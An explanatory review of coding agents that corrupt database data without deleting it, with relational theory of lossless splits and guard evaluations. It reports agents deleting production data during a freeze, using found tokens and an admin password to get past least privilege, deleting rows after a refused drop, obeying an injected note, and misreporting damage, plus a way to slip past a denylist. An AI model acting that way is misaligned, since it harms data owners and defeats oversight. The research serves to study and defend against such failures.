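# Detecting changes to data by coding agents that lose information without deleting anything

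## What does it mean to lose information without deleting anything?

A coding agent is a program built around a large language model that writes code, runs commands, reads the output and decides what to do next. Developers now use them on databases as well as source code. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes teams that give agents live logs and database state and ask them to debug production systems. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (Kalumin and Deshpande, 2026) describes agents that write directly to databases, often with code they generate for one task and then discard. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) recounts cases in which agents deleted production data.

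Some changes leave the tables and rows in place, or seem to, but afterwards nobody can work out what the data used to be. These changes are harder to recognise than deletions, and researchers have begun to count them separately. Kaya and colleagues classify mass updates separately from deletes and drops, and *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, separates 134 reports of destructive operations from 10 of data corruption that deletes nothing.

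An oversight layer is software that reviews an agent's proposed actions before they run and can allow them, block them or escalate them to a person. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a second model that reviews actions and by default blocks production migrations, the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, and many other actions. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send approval requests to a separate reviewer agent, which decides and gives its reasons. These reviewers rely on judgement, but they could in principle also use the exact criteria that database theory provides for when a change is reversible.

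A relational database keeps its data in tables. Its schema declares the tables, their columns, the type of each column and the constraints. Its instance is its contents at one moment. A constraint is a rule that every instance must satisfy, for example that no two customers share an id, which makes the id a key. A functional dependency, written A → B, is the constraint that rows with the same A also have the same B. A transformation is a rule or program that turns one instance into another, possibly under a different schema. A migration is a transformation that someone applies to a live database, usually as a file of code or of SQL, the standard database language. Microsoft's *Managing Migrations*, the manual for one migration tool, describes files with an Up part that applies the change and a Down part that reverts it.

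### A small shop and eight changes

Take a shop with two tables. This is customers:

| id | first_name | last_name | email | phone | plan | balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary Ann | Lee | lee@example.org | NULL | B2 | 10.004 |
| 2 | Omar | Haddad | omar@example.org | '' | A1 | 25.119 |
| 3 | Ines | Costa | ines@example.org | 555-0142 | B1 | 0.500 |
| 4 | Mary | Ann Lee | lee@example.org | 555-0199 | A2 | 3.250 |

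And this is orders:

| id | customer_id | placed_at | product | depot | status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 2026-03-02 09:00+01 | lamp | Lyon | paid |
| 102 | 2 | 2026-03-02 09:00-05 | lamp | Turin | packed |
| 103 | 4 | 2026-03-03 17:30+01 | desk | Lyon | shipped |
| 104 | 3 | 2026-03-04 11:15+00 | chair | Turin | cancelled |

NULL is SQL's marker for a missing value. In this shop, a NULL phone means nobody asked for one, and an empty string (the '' in Omar's row) means the customer has no phone. The shop stores order times as text that ends with the offset from universal time (UTC).

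A plain overwrite can lose information without deleting anything. For example, an agent that means to mark one order as shipped in a table of four, order 102, runs `UPDATE orders SET status = 'shipped'` and forgets the WHERE clause that would have limited the change to that row. Every row and column is still there, but all four orders now have the status "shipped", and their previous statuses are lost. The mistake would lose no information only if the old statuses could be worked out from other data, for example because a constraint tied each status to dates in the same row.

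Rounding the balance is harder to notice. When the agent narrows the column from three decimals to two, PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database system, rounds the stored values to fit. It raises no error for extra digits after the decimal point, though it would for too many digits before it. Customer 1's balance becomes 10.00, as would any of the ten three-decimal balances from 9.995 to 10.004. If a constraint required every balance to be in whole cents, the rounding would change nothing.

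The shop has five plan codes, A1, A2, B1, B2 and B3, and a migration merges them into A and B. The plan column then contains B, A, B, A. Since A stands for two old codes and B for three, 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 different sequences of old codes could have produced this column. No information would be lost if the schema had permitted only one old code for each letter.

NULLs can make programs crash, so an agent might replace each NULL phone number with an empty string. Mary Ann Lee, whose number was NULL because nobody had asked her for it, now looks the same as Omar Haddad, whose number was already an empty string because he has no phone. If a constraint had ruled out empty strings before the change, every empty string afterwards would mark a former NULL, and the change would lose no information. The migration would have to remove that constraint to run.

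Converting a timestamp can lose its time zone offset. Suppose the migration changes placed_at to PostgreSQL's type "timestamp without time zone". PostgreSQL silently ignores any offset in such a value, so orders 101 and 102 both read 09:00, although the customers placed them six hours apart. The type "timestamp with time zone" preserves the moment of each order but not the customer's local clock time, because PostgreSQL converts the value to UTC and does not keep the original offset. Either conversion would be safe if every order carried the same offset. Otherwise the shop needs a separate column for the offset, a remedy that a PostgreSQL developer confirmed in 2026.

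Joining the two name columns into one can lose information even when done as Microsoft's manual recommends. The manual warns that the automatically generated migration causes data loss, because it drops both old columns and adds an empty new one. The suggested repair fills the new column with the first name, a space and the last name before dropping the old columns. This seems to preserve their content, but customers 1 and 4 are now both "Mary Ann Lee", and the boundary between first and last name is lost. The names could be separated again if no first name contained a space, since the first space would then always mark the boundary, and if neither column contained NULL. In standard SQL, joining text to NULL gives NULL, so a missing last name would erase the first name too.

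Customers 1 and 4 share an email address and are presumably the same person. An agent asked to merge duplicates keeps row 1, moves order 103 to it, adds the two balances and deletes row 4. Although this deletes a row, the person and all her orders are still in the database. The merge loses row 4's plan and phone number, how the combined balance of 13.254 was split between the two accounts, and the fact that order 103 was placed under the other account. If the database required each customer to have a unique email address, a rule that merges customers with the same address would have nothing to merge and could do no harm.

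The last change splits a table. Someone notices that the orders table repeats the depot for each product, so they move the pairs of product and depot into a new table called stock and drop the depot column from orders. Every depot name survives in stock, but joining the tables again on product creates false rows. Lamps have left from both Lyon and Turin, so each lamp order matches both depots, and four orders come back as six rows. *A Sophisticate's Introduction to Database Normalization Theory* (Beeri, Bernstein and Goodman) calls this a lossy join. Although the join adds rows, information is lost because nobody can tell the false rows from the true ones. The functional dependency product → depot, which means that each product has only one depot, would prevent this, and database theory has an exact test for which dependencies make a split safe.

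### Lossless and lossy

In all eight cases, two different databases end up the same, and the definition needs nothing more. Write Inst(S), as Arenas, Pérez and colleagues (2009), in *Composition and Inversion of Schema Mappings*, do, for the set of all instances of a schema S, here counting only those that satisfy its constraints. A transformation T is lossless if, for all I and J in Inst(S),

T(I) = T(J) implies I = J.

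The mathematical word is injective. T is lossy if there are two different permitted instances I and J with T(I) = T(J), and those two instances together are a witness pair. Here is one for the joined names, where I and J are copies of the shop's database that differ only in how they divide customer 1's name:

| | first_name | last_name | full_name after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| instance I | Mary Ann | Lee | Mary Ann Lee |
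| instance J | Mary | Ann Lee | Mary Ann Lee |

A single witness pair, I and J, is enough to show that a change loses information. Any program for reversing the change receives the same input in both cases, so it returns the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them. If there is no witness pair, each result comes from exactly one permitted instance, and reversing the change means finding that instance.

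The definition is old and fairly uncontroversial. Beeri and colleagues considered several meanings of "the same information" in 1978, and the most demanding was a one-to-one mapping between the databases of two schemas. Groz, Hidders and colleagues (2026), in *On the generic information capacity of relational schemas*, likewise take lossless to mean injective. They also point out that this definition allows some odd encodings. Suppose a table holds pairs of whole numbers (x, y), and a migration packs each pair into the single number 2^x · 3^y. The change is lossless, because prime factorization is unique and so every pair can be recovered, but the result is impractical to query. To exclude such encodings, Groz and colleagues study only "generic" mappings, which treat all data values alike apart from a fixed finite list of constants. That suits their question of whether one schema can hold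 everything another can. But it would also exclude four of the shop's eight changes, because rounding a number, cutting off an offset, joining two names and adding two balances all depend on the digits or letters inside a value, so plain injectivity is the better test for judging a given migration.

### Deletion is a poor guide to loss

By this definition, a migration can delete a lot of data without losing information. PostgreSQL's *Generated Columns* page has a table of people with a height column in centimetres and a second in inches, which the database always computes from the first. Nobody can write to the second column directly. If a migration drops it, anyone who has the formula can compute every value again. A migration could also safely drop the name columns if it joined their values with a character that no name may contain.

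By contrast, the forgotten WHERE clause removed no row but made the status column meaningless. Treating every UPDATE as suspect doesn't help either, because some UPDATEs lose no information. In one task, Kaya and colleagues asked their agents to raise order totals, which the database stores in cents, by 10% for customers from Turkey. Raising whole-cent amounts by 10% and rounding to the nearest cent is lossless. Amounts one cent apart end up 1.1 cents apart before rounding, so no two round to the same value, and dividing by 1.1 and rounding again recovers each original amount. Cutting the amounts by 10% is lossy, because 5 and 6 cents become 4.5 and 5.4, which are both stored as 5 if halves are rounded up. The two UPDATEs differ by only a digit or so, and a reviewer who looks only at the kind of statement can't tell which one loses information.

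### Which instances count

The definition of loss covers all permitted instances, even when there is only one database to worry about, because no change to a single known instance would count as a loss. If the agent wiped the shop's two tables, a program that inserts the eight rows printed above would restore them perfectly, because the program contains the data. In mathematical terms, every function on a set with one member is injective. Loss means that the result no longer distinguishes between possibilities, so there have to be at least two possibilities.

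The constraints determine what those possibilities are, but the schema may not include all of them. Kalumin and Deshpande report that most databases can enforce keys, conditions on a single row, bans on NULL and foreign keys (an order's customer_id must match an existing customer), but rarely support functional dependencies beyond keys. Rules like product → depot are usually in application code. The shop might follow that rule for years while its schema still permitted a lamp from each depot, and a checker that read only the schema would call the split lossy even though it was safe in practice. The opposite mistake is to rely on a rule that nothing enforces. Agents do not seem to check such rules unprompted. When Kalumin and Deshpande asked two models for SQL without mentioning six of these rules, none of the 60 responses checked any of them.

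The missing rules also can't be inferred from the data alone. Glavic warns students in *Database Design & Normalization* that a dependency can hold in one instance without holding in all of them. For example, the shop's only chair shipped from Turin, but that is little evidence that chairs always ship from there.

We can ask whether a migration's rule is lossless on every instance the schema permits, and separately whether the data in the database today can be recovered. If the rule is lossless, today's data can be recovered, but it may still be recoverable if the rule is lossy. For split tables, Beeri and colleagues give a condition under which every instance of a schema can be recovered intact, and note that particular instances can be recovered even where the condition fails. If both lamps had left from Lyon, splitting the orders table and joining it again would have returned all four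 orders exactly, but the rule would still have been lossy because the schema permits a lamp from Turin.

"Recover" has to mean recovery by a rule fixed in advance, such as "join the two tables again". Restoring from a backup does not count, because a backup makes every change equally recoverable, even a total wipe, so it cannot help distinguish a harmless migration from a harmful one.

A lossy rule may leave today's data unchanged, but the result alone does not show whether it did. Suppose the agent rounds balances to whole cents when all of them are already in whole cents. No balance changes, but someone who sees a balance of 10.00 a week later cannot tell whether it was always 10.00 or was rounded from 10.004. To know, a person or program must have compared the two versions while the original still existed. That comparison covers only one database at one moment, but the same migration file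 may run on a laptop, a test server and in production, and a live database can gain new rows between the review and the run.

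## What damage have coding agents done to data, and did the guards notice?

The best-known cases of agents damaging data are all deletions or resets. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding platform, when the agent deleted his live database during a freeze on all changes. Fortune reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies and then told Lemkin a rollback would not work, though he did recover the data.

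In February 2026 an agent destroyed the production database of DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses, along with its automated snapshots. Alexey Grigorev, who ran the platform's infrastructure, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his newsletter alexeyondata. He had asked Claude Code to remove some duplicate cloud resources created by an earlier run. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that keeps a "state file" listing the infrastructure it manages. Without Grigorev noticing, the agent replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the production system, then had Terraform destroy everything on the list. Amazon restored the database a day later from a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his account.

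PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credentials problem in a test environment, found an access token on the machine and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's host. The volume held the production database and its backups. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the founder spent hours helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* reports that Railway's API used to carry out such deletions immediately and now delays them by 48 hours.

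The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* is based on a developer's Reddit post from July 2026. A Claude Opus 5 agent was using the migration tool Prisma to repair the schema of a production database hosted on Supabase. Prisma needed a disposable "shadow" database, which it emptied at the start of every run. The agent gave it the address of the production database instead, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Prisma's newest version no longer uses a shadow database, as Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*.

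### Why silent losses rarely get reported

Documented cases of silent loss are scarce. None of the incident reports above is about one, and *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* catalogues far more destructive operations than cases of data corruption without deletion. But this is weak evidence that silent losses are rare, because they are much harder to notice than deletions.

Grigorev found out about his deletion because the course platform was down. *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, describes an agent that the poster had asked to analyse a connection error. It deleted the database and set up an empty one, and an empty database is also hard to miss. Rounding balances or merging plan codes causes no outage, so people may not notice the change until months later, when a customer complains or an audit fails. By then it may be impossible to tell whether an agent,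 a colleague or an old bug was responsible.

Public collections of incidents probably filter out such cases too. In *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the OECD's incident monitor explains that it lists the case because AI's involvement is explicit and the harm has already happened, but a silent loss could easily fail both conditions.

The replaced state file in the DataTalks.Club case was close to a silent loss. A state file was still in the right place and format, so nothing seemed to be missing. Grigorev learned of the replacement only because of the destruction that followed.

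### Twenty-two scripted mistakes

Researchers can use experiments to look for damage that nobody would report. Kaya and colleagues published one such experiment in November 2026, using data from an invented online shop with a production and a staging (test) environment. In the first part, which involved no AI, scripts made 22 typical mistakes on four relational database systems (PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite). The mistakes included dropping a table, updating every row, narrowing a column's type, and running a staging cleanup on production. To measure the damage, the researchers marked every fiftieth production record as protected and compared the protected records before and after each mistake. They counted a record as lost if its contents had changed, even if it was still there.

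Without preparation, almost every mistake that damaged data did so permanently, and the system made little difference. The only exception was a script that dropped a table inside a transaction (a group of statements that a database can cancel together) and then cancelled the transaction. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB did not.

The researchers then tested two kinds of guard. The first was least privilege, which gives the agent's account only the permissions that the vendor's documentation recommends for an application. In this test, the account could read, insert, update and delete rows but could not change the schema. The second was a denylist, a filter in front of the database that blocks statements whose text matches a list of dangerous patterns. They tested a simple version that looked for keywords and a stronger one that first cleaned up comments and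 spacing and applied more patterns.

The table shows how many permanent losses each guard prevented. Each case is one mistake on one database system. SQLite is absent because it has no user accounts to restrict.

| Kind of mistake | Cases | Least privilege | Simple denylist | Stronger denylist | Least privilege plus stronger denylist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables or other objects | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
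| Mass delete | 12 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Mass update | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Schema change | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Drop using an administrator password the agent found | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Staging cleanup run on production | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Wipe everything" command | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Command written to evade the denylist | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop inside a transaction, then cancelled | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

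Least privilege stopped none of the mass updates, because applications need permission to update rows. An ordinary database permission covers a kind of statement on a table, so an account that can mark one order as shipped can also mark all of them. It would not block the update with the forgotten WHERE clause in the previous section's shop example.

The stronger denylist missed three schema changes, all of which narrowed a column's type. If the shop's balance column has the type `numeric(10,3)`, with three decimals, then `ALTER TABLE customers ALTER COLUMN balance TYPE numeric(10,2)` rounds every balance to two. The same statement with `numeric(12,4)` loses nothing. To tell them apart, a guard needs the column's current type, which is not in the statement. Least privilege did block the narrowing, but only because it blocks every schema change, including harmless ones. Somebody with a more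 powerful account still has to run the legitimate migrations.

The stronger denylist's perfect score on mass updates is very weak evidence that it works, as Kaya and colleagues point out. They wrote the mistakes and the denylist in the same week. The mass updates in their collection have no WHERE clause, and the denylist has a rule against an UPDATE without one. Adding `WHERE id > 0` to the shop's faulty update would get it past such a rule and still change all four orders. The rule would also block harmless updates meant to apply to every row, such as raising all prices by 10%.

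Backups did far better than either guard. The scripts caused 68 permanent losses across the four systems without backups, and none with the minimum backup that each vendor recommends. On MySQL and MariaDB, however, an administrator account that one mistake had created survived the restore. The conditions were also ideal. The researchers made the backup just before the mistake and restored it within ten minutes, and nobody else changed the data in between. Someone who discovers a silent loss after three months has to work out when it happened, find a backup from before then, if one still exists, and recover the lost data without undoing three months of legitimate changes.

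### Live agents in the same shop

For the second part, Kaya and colleagues ran 9,468 trials with live agents on nine database systems, including several that are not relational. The agents used six small open-weight models. Each prompt made an ordinary request (freeing disk space, repairing a nightly report that kept failing, tidying up production) and did not mention the hazard it involved. The agents had up to 15 turns to run statements, list what was in the database and report what they had done. They used either the default account, which often had full privileges, or the least-privilege one. The researchers did not test the denylists in this part.

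With default accounts, the share of trials that permanently lost protected records ranged from zero on Cassandra to about 15% on MySQL and SQLite. In 215 of the 392 trials with such a loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, and the original orders survived. In 154 of those 215, the agent was literally following its instructions to remove everything except certain tables, which did not include the backup. In the other 61, it was trying to free disk space. If a rule kept the backup identical to the original, dropping it would lose no information, though the shop would be less protected against the next mistake.

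On PostgreSQL, least privilege cut the number of trials with a permanent loss from 59 to 22 out of 432, but the number in which original records were lost stayed at 21. Least privilege mostly saved the backup copy, because agents lost the original records through row deletions that the account allowed. In the disk-space task, when the database refused to drop or empty a table, agents deleted rows from the same table instead in 6 of 36 paired trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

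A few agents got around the restriction by using an administrator's password that the researchers had left in one of the tables. This happened in 24 of 4,032 least-privilege trials, and in 18 of those 24 the agents used the password to make a schema change that their own account could not make. So even a complete ban on schema changes works only if the agent can't find an account with more privileges.

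The task closest to silent loss was the 10% price rise for customers from Turkey. In 12 of 324 trials with default accounts, agents damaged protected records that they had no reason to touch. One of the 12 was a false alarm by the definition of loss used here, because the agent had only renamed the orders table. Every row was intact, but the scoring program looked for the table under its old name and counted it as lost.

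The databases' built-in recovery features were also designed to reverse deletions. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, and these snapshots reversed the loss in 82 of 83 trials. The remaining loss came from an UPDATE, and Cassandra doesn't take a snapshot before updates. One trial is weak evidence, but ClickHouse has the same limitation. It can restore a dropped table within eight minutes by default, but it cannot roll back an update.

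Even researchers looking for damage overlooked some of it. In the task about the failing report, agents deleted production orders in 19 of 612 trials without touching a protected record. The scoring program detected no loss, and Kaya and colleagues found these deletions only when they read the transcripts. In another task, a customer support note contained an instruction to delete all cancelled orders. In eight trials on OpenSearch, a search database, agents obeyed by marking the orders as deleted instead of removing them. The program's test for obedience counted missing orders, so it detected none of the eight.

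The agents did not reliably report the damage themselves. Of 739 trials with damage, 149 ended without a usable account of it, mostly because the agent had run out of turns. At least 26 of the 616 reports that agents wrote missed or denied the change.

All these rates come from small models, compressed to run on one laptop, in a synthetic shop with about a dozen different tasks. The scoring program checked only one record in fifty, and no human independently validated its results. The percentages may be quite different for a stronger agent in a real company. The mechanisms should carry over better, since account permissions and the timing of Cassandra's snapshots don't depend on the model. But the study covers only statements sent to a database. The Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS agents caused damage through deployment tools and cloud platforms, where none of these guards would have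 applied.

### Do larger models do better?

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 716 tasks. Each task puts an agent in an isolated copy of a software project and gives it a reasonable request. In 289 tasks, someone has hidden malicious instructions in the project's files or in tool output. In 186, there is no attacker, but the agent can take either a safe route or a risky shortcut. In the other 241, something in the project, such as a README file or a code comment, shows that carrying out the request directly would be unsafe.

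After each run, a program compares the agent's commands with harmful patterns written for that task and checks the resulting changes against general safety rules. A language model then looks for harm that the program missed. Hu and colleagues leave out runs in which the agent failed to do anything useful or refused without good reason, so a model can't score well by doing nothing.

The rate of harmful runs ranged from 54.7% for Opus 4.6 to 84.7% for DeepSeek-R1, with GPT-5.4 at 63.9%. Across all models, 68.3% of runs were harmful even in the tasks without an attacker, and 82.5% in the tasks with a warning in the project. Every task contains a trap, so these rates don't estimate how often agents do harm in ordinary work. But they suggest that the results of Kaya and colleagues aren't just a product of small models.

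One of SABER's eight categories covers the loss, corruption or broad reset of application data, and 77.9% of runs in it were harmful. Opus 4.6, the safest model overall, did about as badly as the others in this category, with harm rates between 78% and 83% in all three kinds of task. SABER does not separate corruption from deletion, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the harm was silent.

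The agents rarely noticed what they had done. Of 6,015 harmful runs, only 103 ended with the agent stopping because it had recognised a danger. In one task, the agent had to test a migration script that secretly dropped two tables. GPT-5.4 ran the script, then inspected it, realised that data was gone and stopped. Ling-flash-2.0 assumed the tables were missing because nobody had set up the database yet, and ran the script again.

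Fixed rules caught 4,198 of the harmful runs, and the language model found the other 1,817. The people who wrote many of the rules knew where the traps were, which makes the first result less encouraging for rule-based guards. The language model's results are more promising, since people who checked a sample of 360 runs it had judged agreed with its verdict in 350. However, it judged finished runs, with access to the commands and their output, whereas an oversight layer has to decide before the command runs.

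### Rules that the schema leaves out

An agent can also do damage without changing any existing value, by adding data that breaks a rule. Kalumin and Deshpande tested this in October 2026 with six rules that were missing from the schema. For each rule, they described one specific insert or update and asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write the SQL five times each. They inspected the SQL without running it, and found that none of the 60 responses checked any of the six rules.

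They then repeated the requests with all six rules written in the prompt. This helped, but the results were inconsistent. In 40 of the 60 responses, the SQL skipped the write if it would break a rule, but didn't raise an error, so a program that doesn't check how many rows changed would treat the write as successful. Another 15 raised an error, four still had no check, and one was empty. Simple checks like these can also fail when two agents write at the same time, and only one of the 60 responses used PostgreSQL's general protection against that. Some of the SQL also contained placeholders that the model hadn't flagged, which could have been stored in the database as real data.

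A broken rule can turn a safe migration into a lossy one. Splitting the shop's orders table, for instance, is safe as long as the application code keeps each product in a single depot. If an agent bypasses the application and inserts a lamp order from a second depot, the split loses track of which depot each lamp order came from. Review could miss this because the insert only adds a row, and the migration may have been approved before the insert was made. To prevent the loss, a reviewer has to know about the rule when the agent proposes the insert, or check that the data still obeys it just before the migration runs.

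## When can a table be split or joined without loss?

Whether splitting a table loses information depends on the rules its data obeys. By the end of the 1970s, database theorists had worked out exactly which rules guarantee that a split loses nothing. Their results use two operations. The projection of a table R onto some of its columns, written R[X, Y], keeps only those columns. The theory treats a table as a set of rows, so rows that become identical merge into one. The natural join of two tables, written ⋈, combines each row of one with every row of the other that has the same values in the shared columns.

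Suppose a shop has this table:

| customer | product | warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | lamp | Oslo |
| Bo | lamp | Riga |

A migration splits it into a customer-product table, with the rows (Ann, lamp) and (Bo, lamp), and a product-warehouse table, with the rows (lamp, Oslo) and (lamp, Riga). The only column they share is product, which contains "lamp" everywhere, so the natural join pairs each customer with each warehouse:

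| customer | product | warehouse | in the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | lamp | Oslo | yes |
| Ann | lamp | Riga | no |
| Bo | lamp | Oslo | no |
| Bo | lamp | Riga | yes |

Database textbooks call the two new rows spurious. As with the lamp orders in the first section, the extra rows show that information was lost. The join always returns every original row, because both halves of each row still exist and still match, so any error in the result must be extra rows. The narrow tables don't record which halves belonged together. A table with (Ann, lamp, Riga) and (Bo, lamp, Oslo) would have produced the same two narrow tables, so it forms a witness pair with the original.

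Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University (1998) define a lossless-join decomposition as a split of R into R1, ..., Rn such that every instance r that the constraints permit satisfies

r = r[R1] ⋈ ... ⋈ r[Rn].

Such a split is lossless, since the join reverses it. The definition is a little stricter than injectivity, because the join itself must reverse the split. If a constraint fixed Ann's warehouse as Oslo and Bo's as Riga, anyone could restore the table from the customers' names, but the join would still return four rows.

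### Heath's theorem

The simplest condition for a safe split is Heath's theorem, which appears as a question in the University of Cambridge's *Computer Science Tripos Part IB* (2012). Let X, Y and Z be separate groups of columns that together make up R. If R satisfies the functional dependency X → Y, then

R = R[X, Y] ⋈ R[X, Z].

We already know that the join returns every row of R, so we only have to prove that it returns no spurious rows. Suppose the join returns (x, y, z). Then (x, y) came from some row (x, y, z') of R, and (x, z) came from some row (x, y', z) of R. These two rows agree on X, so by the dependency they also agree on Y, and y' = y. The row (x, y', z) is therefore (x, y, z), so (x, y, z) is in R.

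*Heath's Theorem* (Jaffray, 2024) explains the result by treating R[X, Y] as a lookup table. If each town lies in one region, we can move the town and region pairs into their own table, drop the region column from the original, and look up the region when we need it.

For Ann and Bo, the dependency product → warehouse would make the split safe, because all lamps would then come from one warehouse. The dependency product → customer would also make it safe. The dependency customer → warehouse holds in the table above, but it would not make this split safe, because it also holds after we swap the two warehouses. It would instead make it safe to split the table into customer-product and customer-warehouse.

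Beeri and colleagues report a converse to Heath's theorem. If all the constraints are functional dependencies, a two-way split is lossless only if the shared columns determine all the columns of one of the two tables. To see why, suppose they don't fully determine either table. Take two rows that agree on the shared columns and everything those columns determine, and differ everywhere else. Then swap their Z parts, as we swapped the warehouses. The new rows agree on exactly the same columns as the old ones, so they obey the same dependencies. They also have the same projections but form a different table, so the two tables are a witness pair.

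This gives a fast test for a two-way split. The test starts with the set of shared columns. Whenever the set contains the left side of a dependency, the test adds the right side, until nothing changes. The split is lossless if the final set contains every column of one of the narrow tables. Beeri and colleagues cite a version that runs in time proportional to the size of the input.

A lossless split can still make a rule about the data harder to enforce. O'Reilly's *Preserving FDs* describes a table of suppliers in which all suppliers in a city have the same status. Splitting it into one table with each supplier's city and another with each supplier's status loses nothing, because the supplier number is a key of both. But the rule city → status now spans two tables, and a constraint on either table alone cannot enforce it. Someone could give two suppliers in one city different statuses. If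 a Down migration later rejoined the tables, the result would break the old rule.

### When no functional dependency holds

Some tables can be split without loss even though no functional dependency guarantees it. The textbook chapter *Multivalued Dependencies, Join Dependencies and Further Normal Forms* gives the example of flight 106, which flies on Mondays and Thursdays and can use a Boeing 747 or a Lockheed 1011 on either day. The table has four rows for this flight, one for each combination of day and plane. The flight number determines neither the day nor the plane, but we can split the table into flight-day and flight-plane tables and join them again without creating spurious rows.

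Now suppose the 1011 cannot fly on Mondays. The table then has only three rows for flight 106, but splitting it gives the same narrow tables as before, so the two versions of the table are a witness pair. The earlier split was safe only because every plane that could fly on one day could fly on the other.

Fagin (1977) made this kind of rule precise in *Multivalued Dependencies and a New Normal Form for Relational Databases*. The multivalued dependency X ↠ Y holds in R if, whenever R contains (x, y, z) and (x, y', z'), it also contains (x, y, z'). Fagin proved that R equals R[X, Y] ⋈ R[X, Z] exactly when X ↠ Y holds. The join returns (x, y, z') whenever R contains a row with x and y and a row with x and z'. The dependency requires R to contain all these rows already, so the join adds no spurious ones. A functional dependency is the special case in which each x has only one y.

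We can check this condition by counting. For each value of X, the number of rows must equal the number of different Y values times the number of different Z values. Flight 106 passes with four rows, since 2 × 2 = 4, and fails with three. The lamp fails too, because it has two customers and two warehouses but only two rows.

Beeri and colleagues note that this condition is exact for a single instance as well as for a whole schema. For a single instance, a functional dependency is sufficient but not necessary, as the four-row version of flight 106 shows. A checker can therefore use the count to test whether the join would restore the current data, even without any information about the constraints.

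Splits into three or more tables need another generalisation. A join dependency is the rule that a table equals the join of a given list of its projections. Take six orders:

| customer | product | warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | lamp | Oslo |
| Ann | desk | Riga |
| Cy | chair | Turin |
| Dee | chair | Lyon |
| Eve | sofa | Bonn |
| Fay | shelf | Bonn |

No split of this table into two is lossless. If we split it on customer, for example, the join wrongly pairs Ann's lamp with Riga. But if we split it into three tables (customer-product, customer-warehouse and product-warehouse), the join returns exactly the six original rows, because the product-warehouse table has no row for a lamp in Riga. The textbook chapter has a table with the same pattern. Beeri and colleagues add that for any number of tables above two, some splits into that many tables are lossless only when all of them are kept.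 A checker that examined the split tables only two at a time would therefore raise false alarms.

### The chase

Aho, Beeri and Ullman published a test for splits into any number of tables in *The Theory of Joins in Relational Databases* (1979). Researchers now call it the chase. With functional dependencies, it works like this:

1. Write one row for each narrow table. In the columns that the narrow table keeps, write plain letters: a, b, c and so on. In every other column, write a numbered letter that appears nowhere else, such as b1.
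2. Look for a dependency X → Y and two rows that agree on X but not on Y. Make their Y entries equal by replacing one with the other wherever it occurs. If one of them is a plain letter, keep that one.
3. Repeat the second step until some row consists entirely of plain letters or no dependency changes anything.
4. The split is a lossless-join decomposition if there is a row of plain letters, and otherwise it is not.

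The plain letters stand for an arbitrary row that the join returns. The join can return this row only if the original table had a row to supply each piece of it. The first step lists those rows, with numbered letters for their unknown values. Each use of a dependency shows that two values must be equal. If one of the listed rows becomes (a, b, c, ...), the row that the join returned was in the original table, so it is not spurious.

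The University of Washington's *Introduction to Data Management CSE 344* uses a table with columns A, B, C and D, split into AD, AC and BCD, under the dependencies A → B, B → C and CD → A. To make it concrete, let A be an employee, B a team, C a site and D a desk number. Each employee belongs to one team, each team works at one site, and each desk at a site belongs to one employee, although an employee may have several desks. The chase starts with three rows:

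| narrow table | A (employee) | B (team) | C (site) | D (desk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD | a | b1 | c1 | d |
| AC | a | b2 | c | d2 |
| BCD | a3 | b | c | d |

The AD and AC rows have the same employee, so by A → B they have the same team, and b2 becomes b1. By B → C they then have the same site, and c1 becomes c. The AD and BCD rows now have the same site and desk, so by CD → A they have the same employee, and a3 becomes a. The BCD row is now (a, b, c, d), so the split is lossless.

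Suppose the company introduces desk sharing, so that CD → A no longer holds. The first two steps are the same, but then the chase stops:

| narrow table | A (employee) | B (team) | C (site) | D (desk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD | a | b1 | c | d |
| AC | a | b1 | c | d2 |
| BCD | a3 | b | c | d |

No row has only plain letters, so the chase fails. A failed chase also produces a counterexample. If we read the letters as data, this table satisfies the two remaining dependencies, but splitting and rejoining it adds the spurious row (a, b, c, d).

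The counterexample shows only that the join fails to restore the table. A witness pair shows that no other program could restore it either. Suppose Ann is in Sales, Bo is in Support, and they share desk 7 in Oslo. If they exchanged teams, all three narrow tables would stay the same, because none of them records who belongs to which team. The tables record only that Ann and Bo both use desk 7, that both work in Oslo, and that both teams use desk 7 in Oslo. If the schema's documentation still contained the old rule about desks, a checker that relied on that rule would wrongly approve the split.

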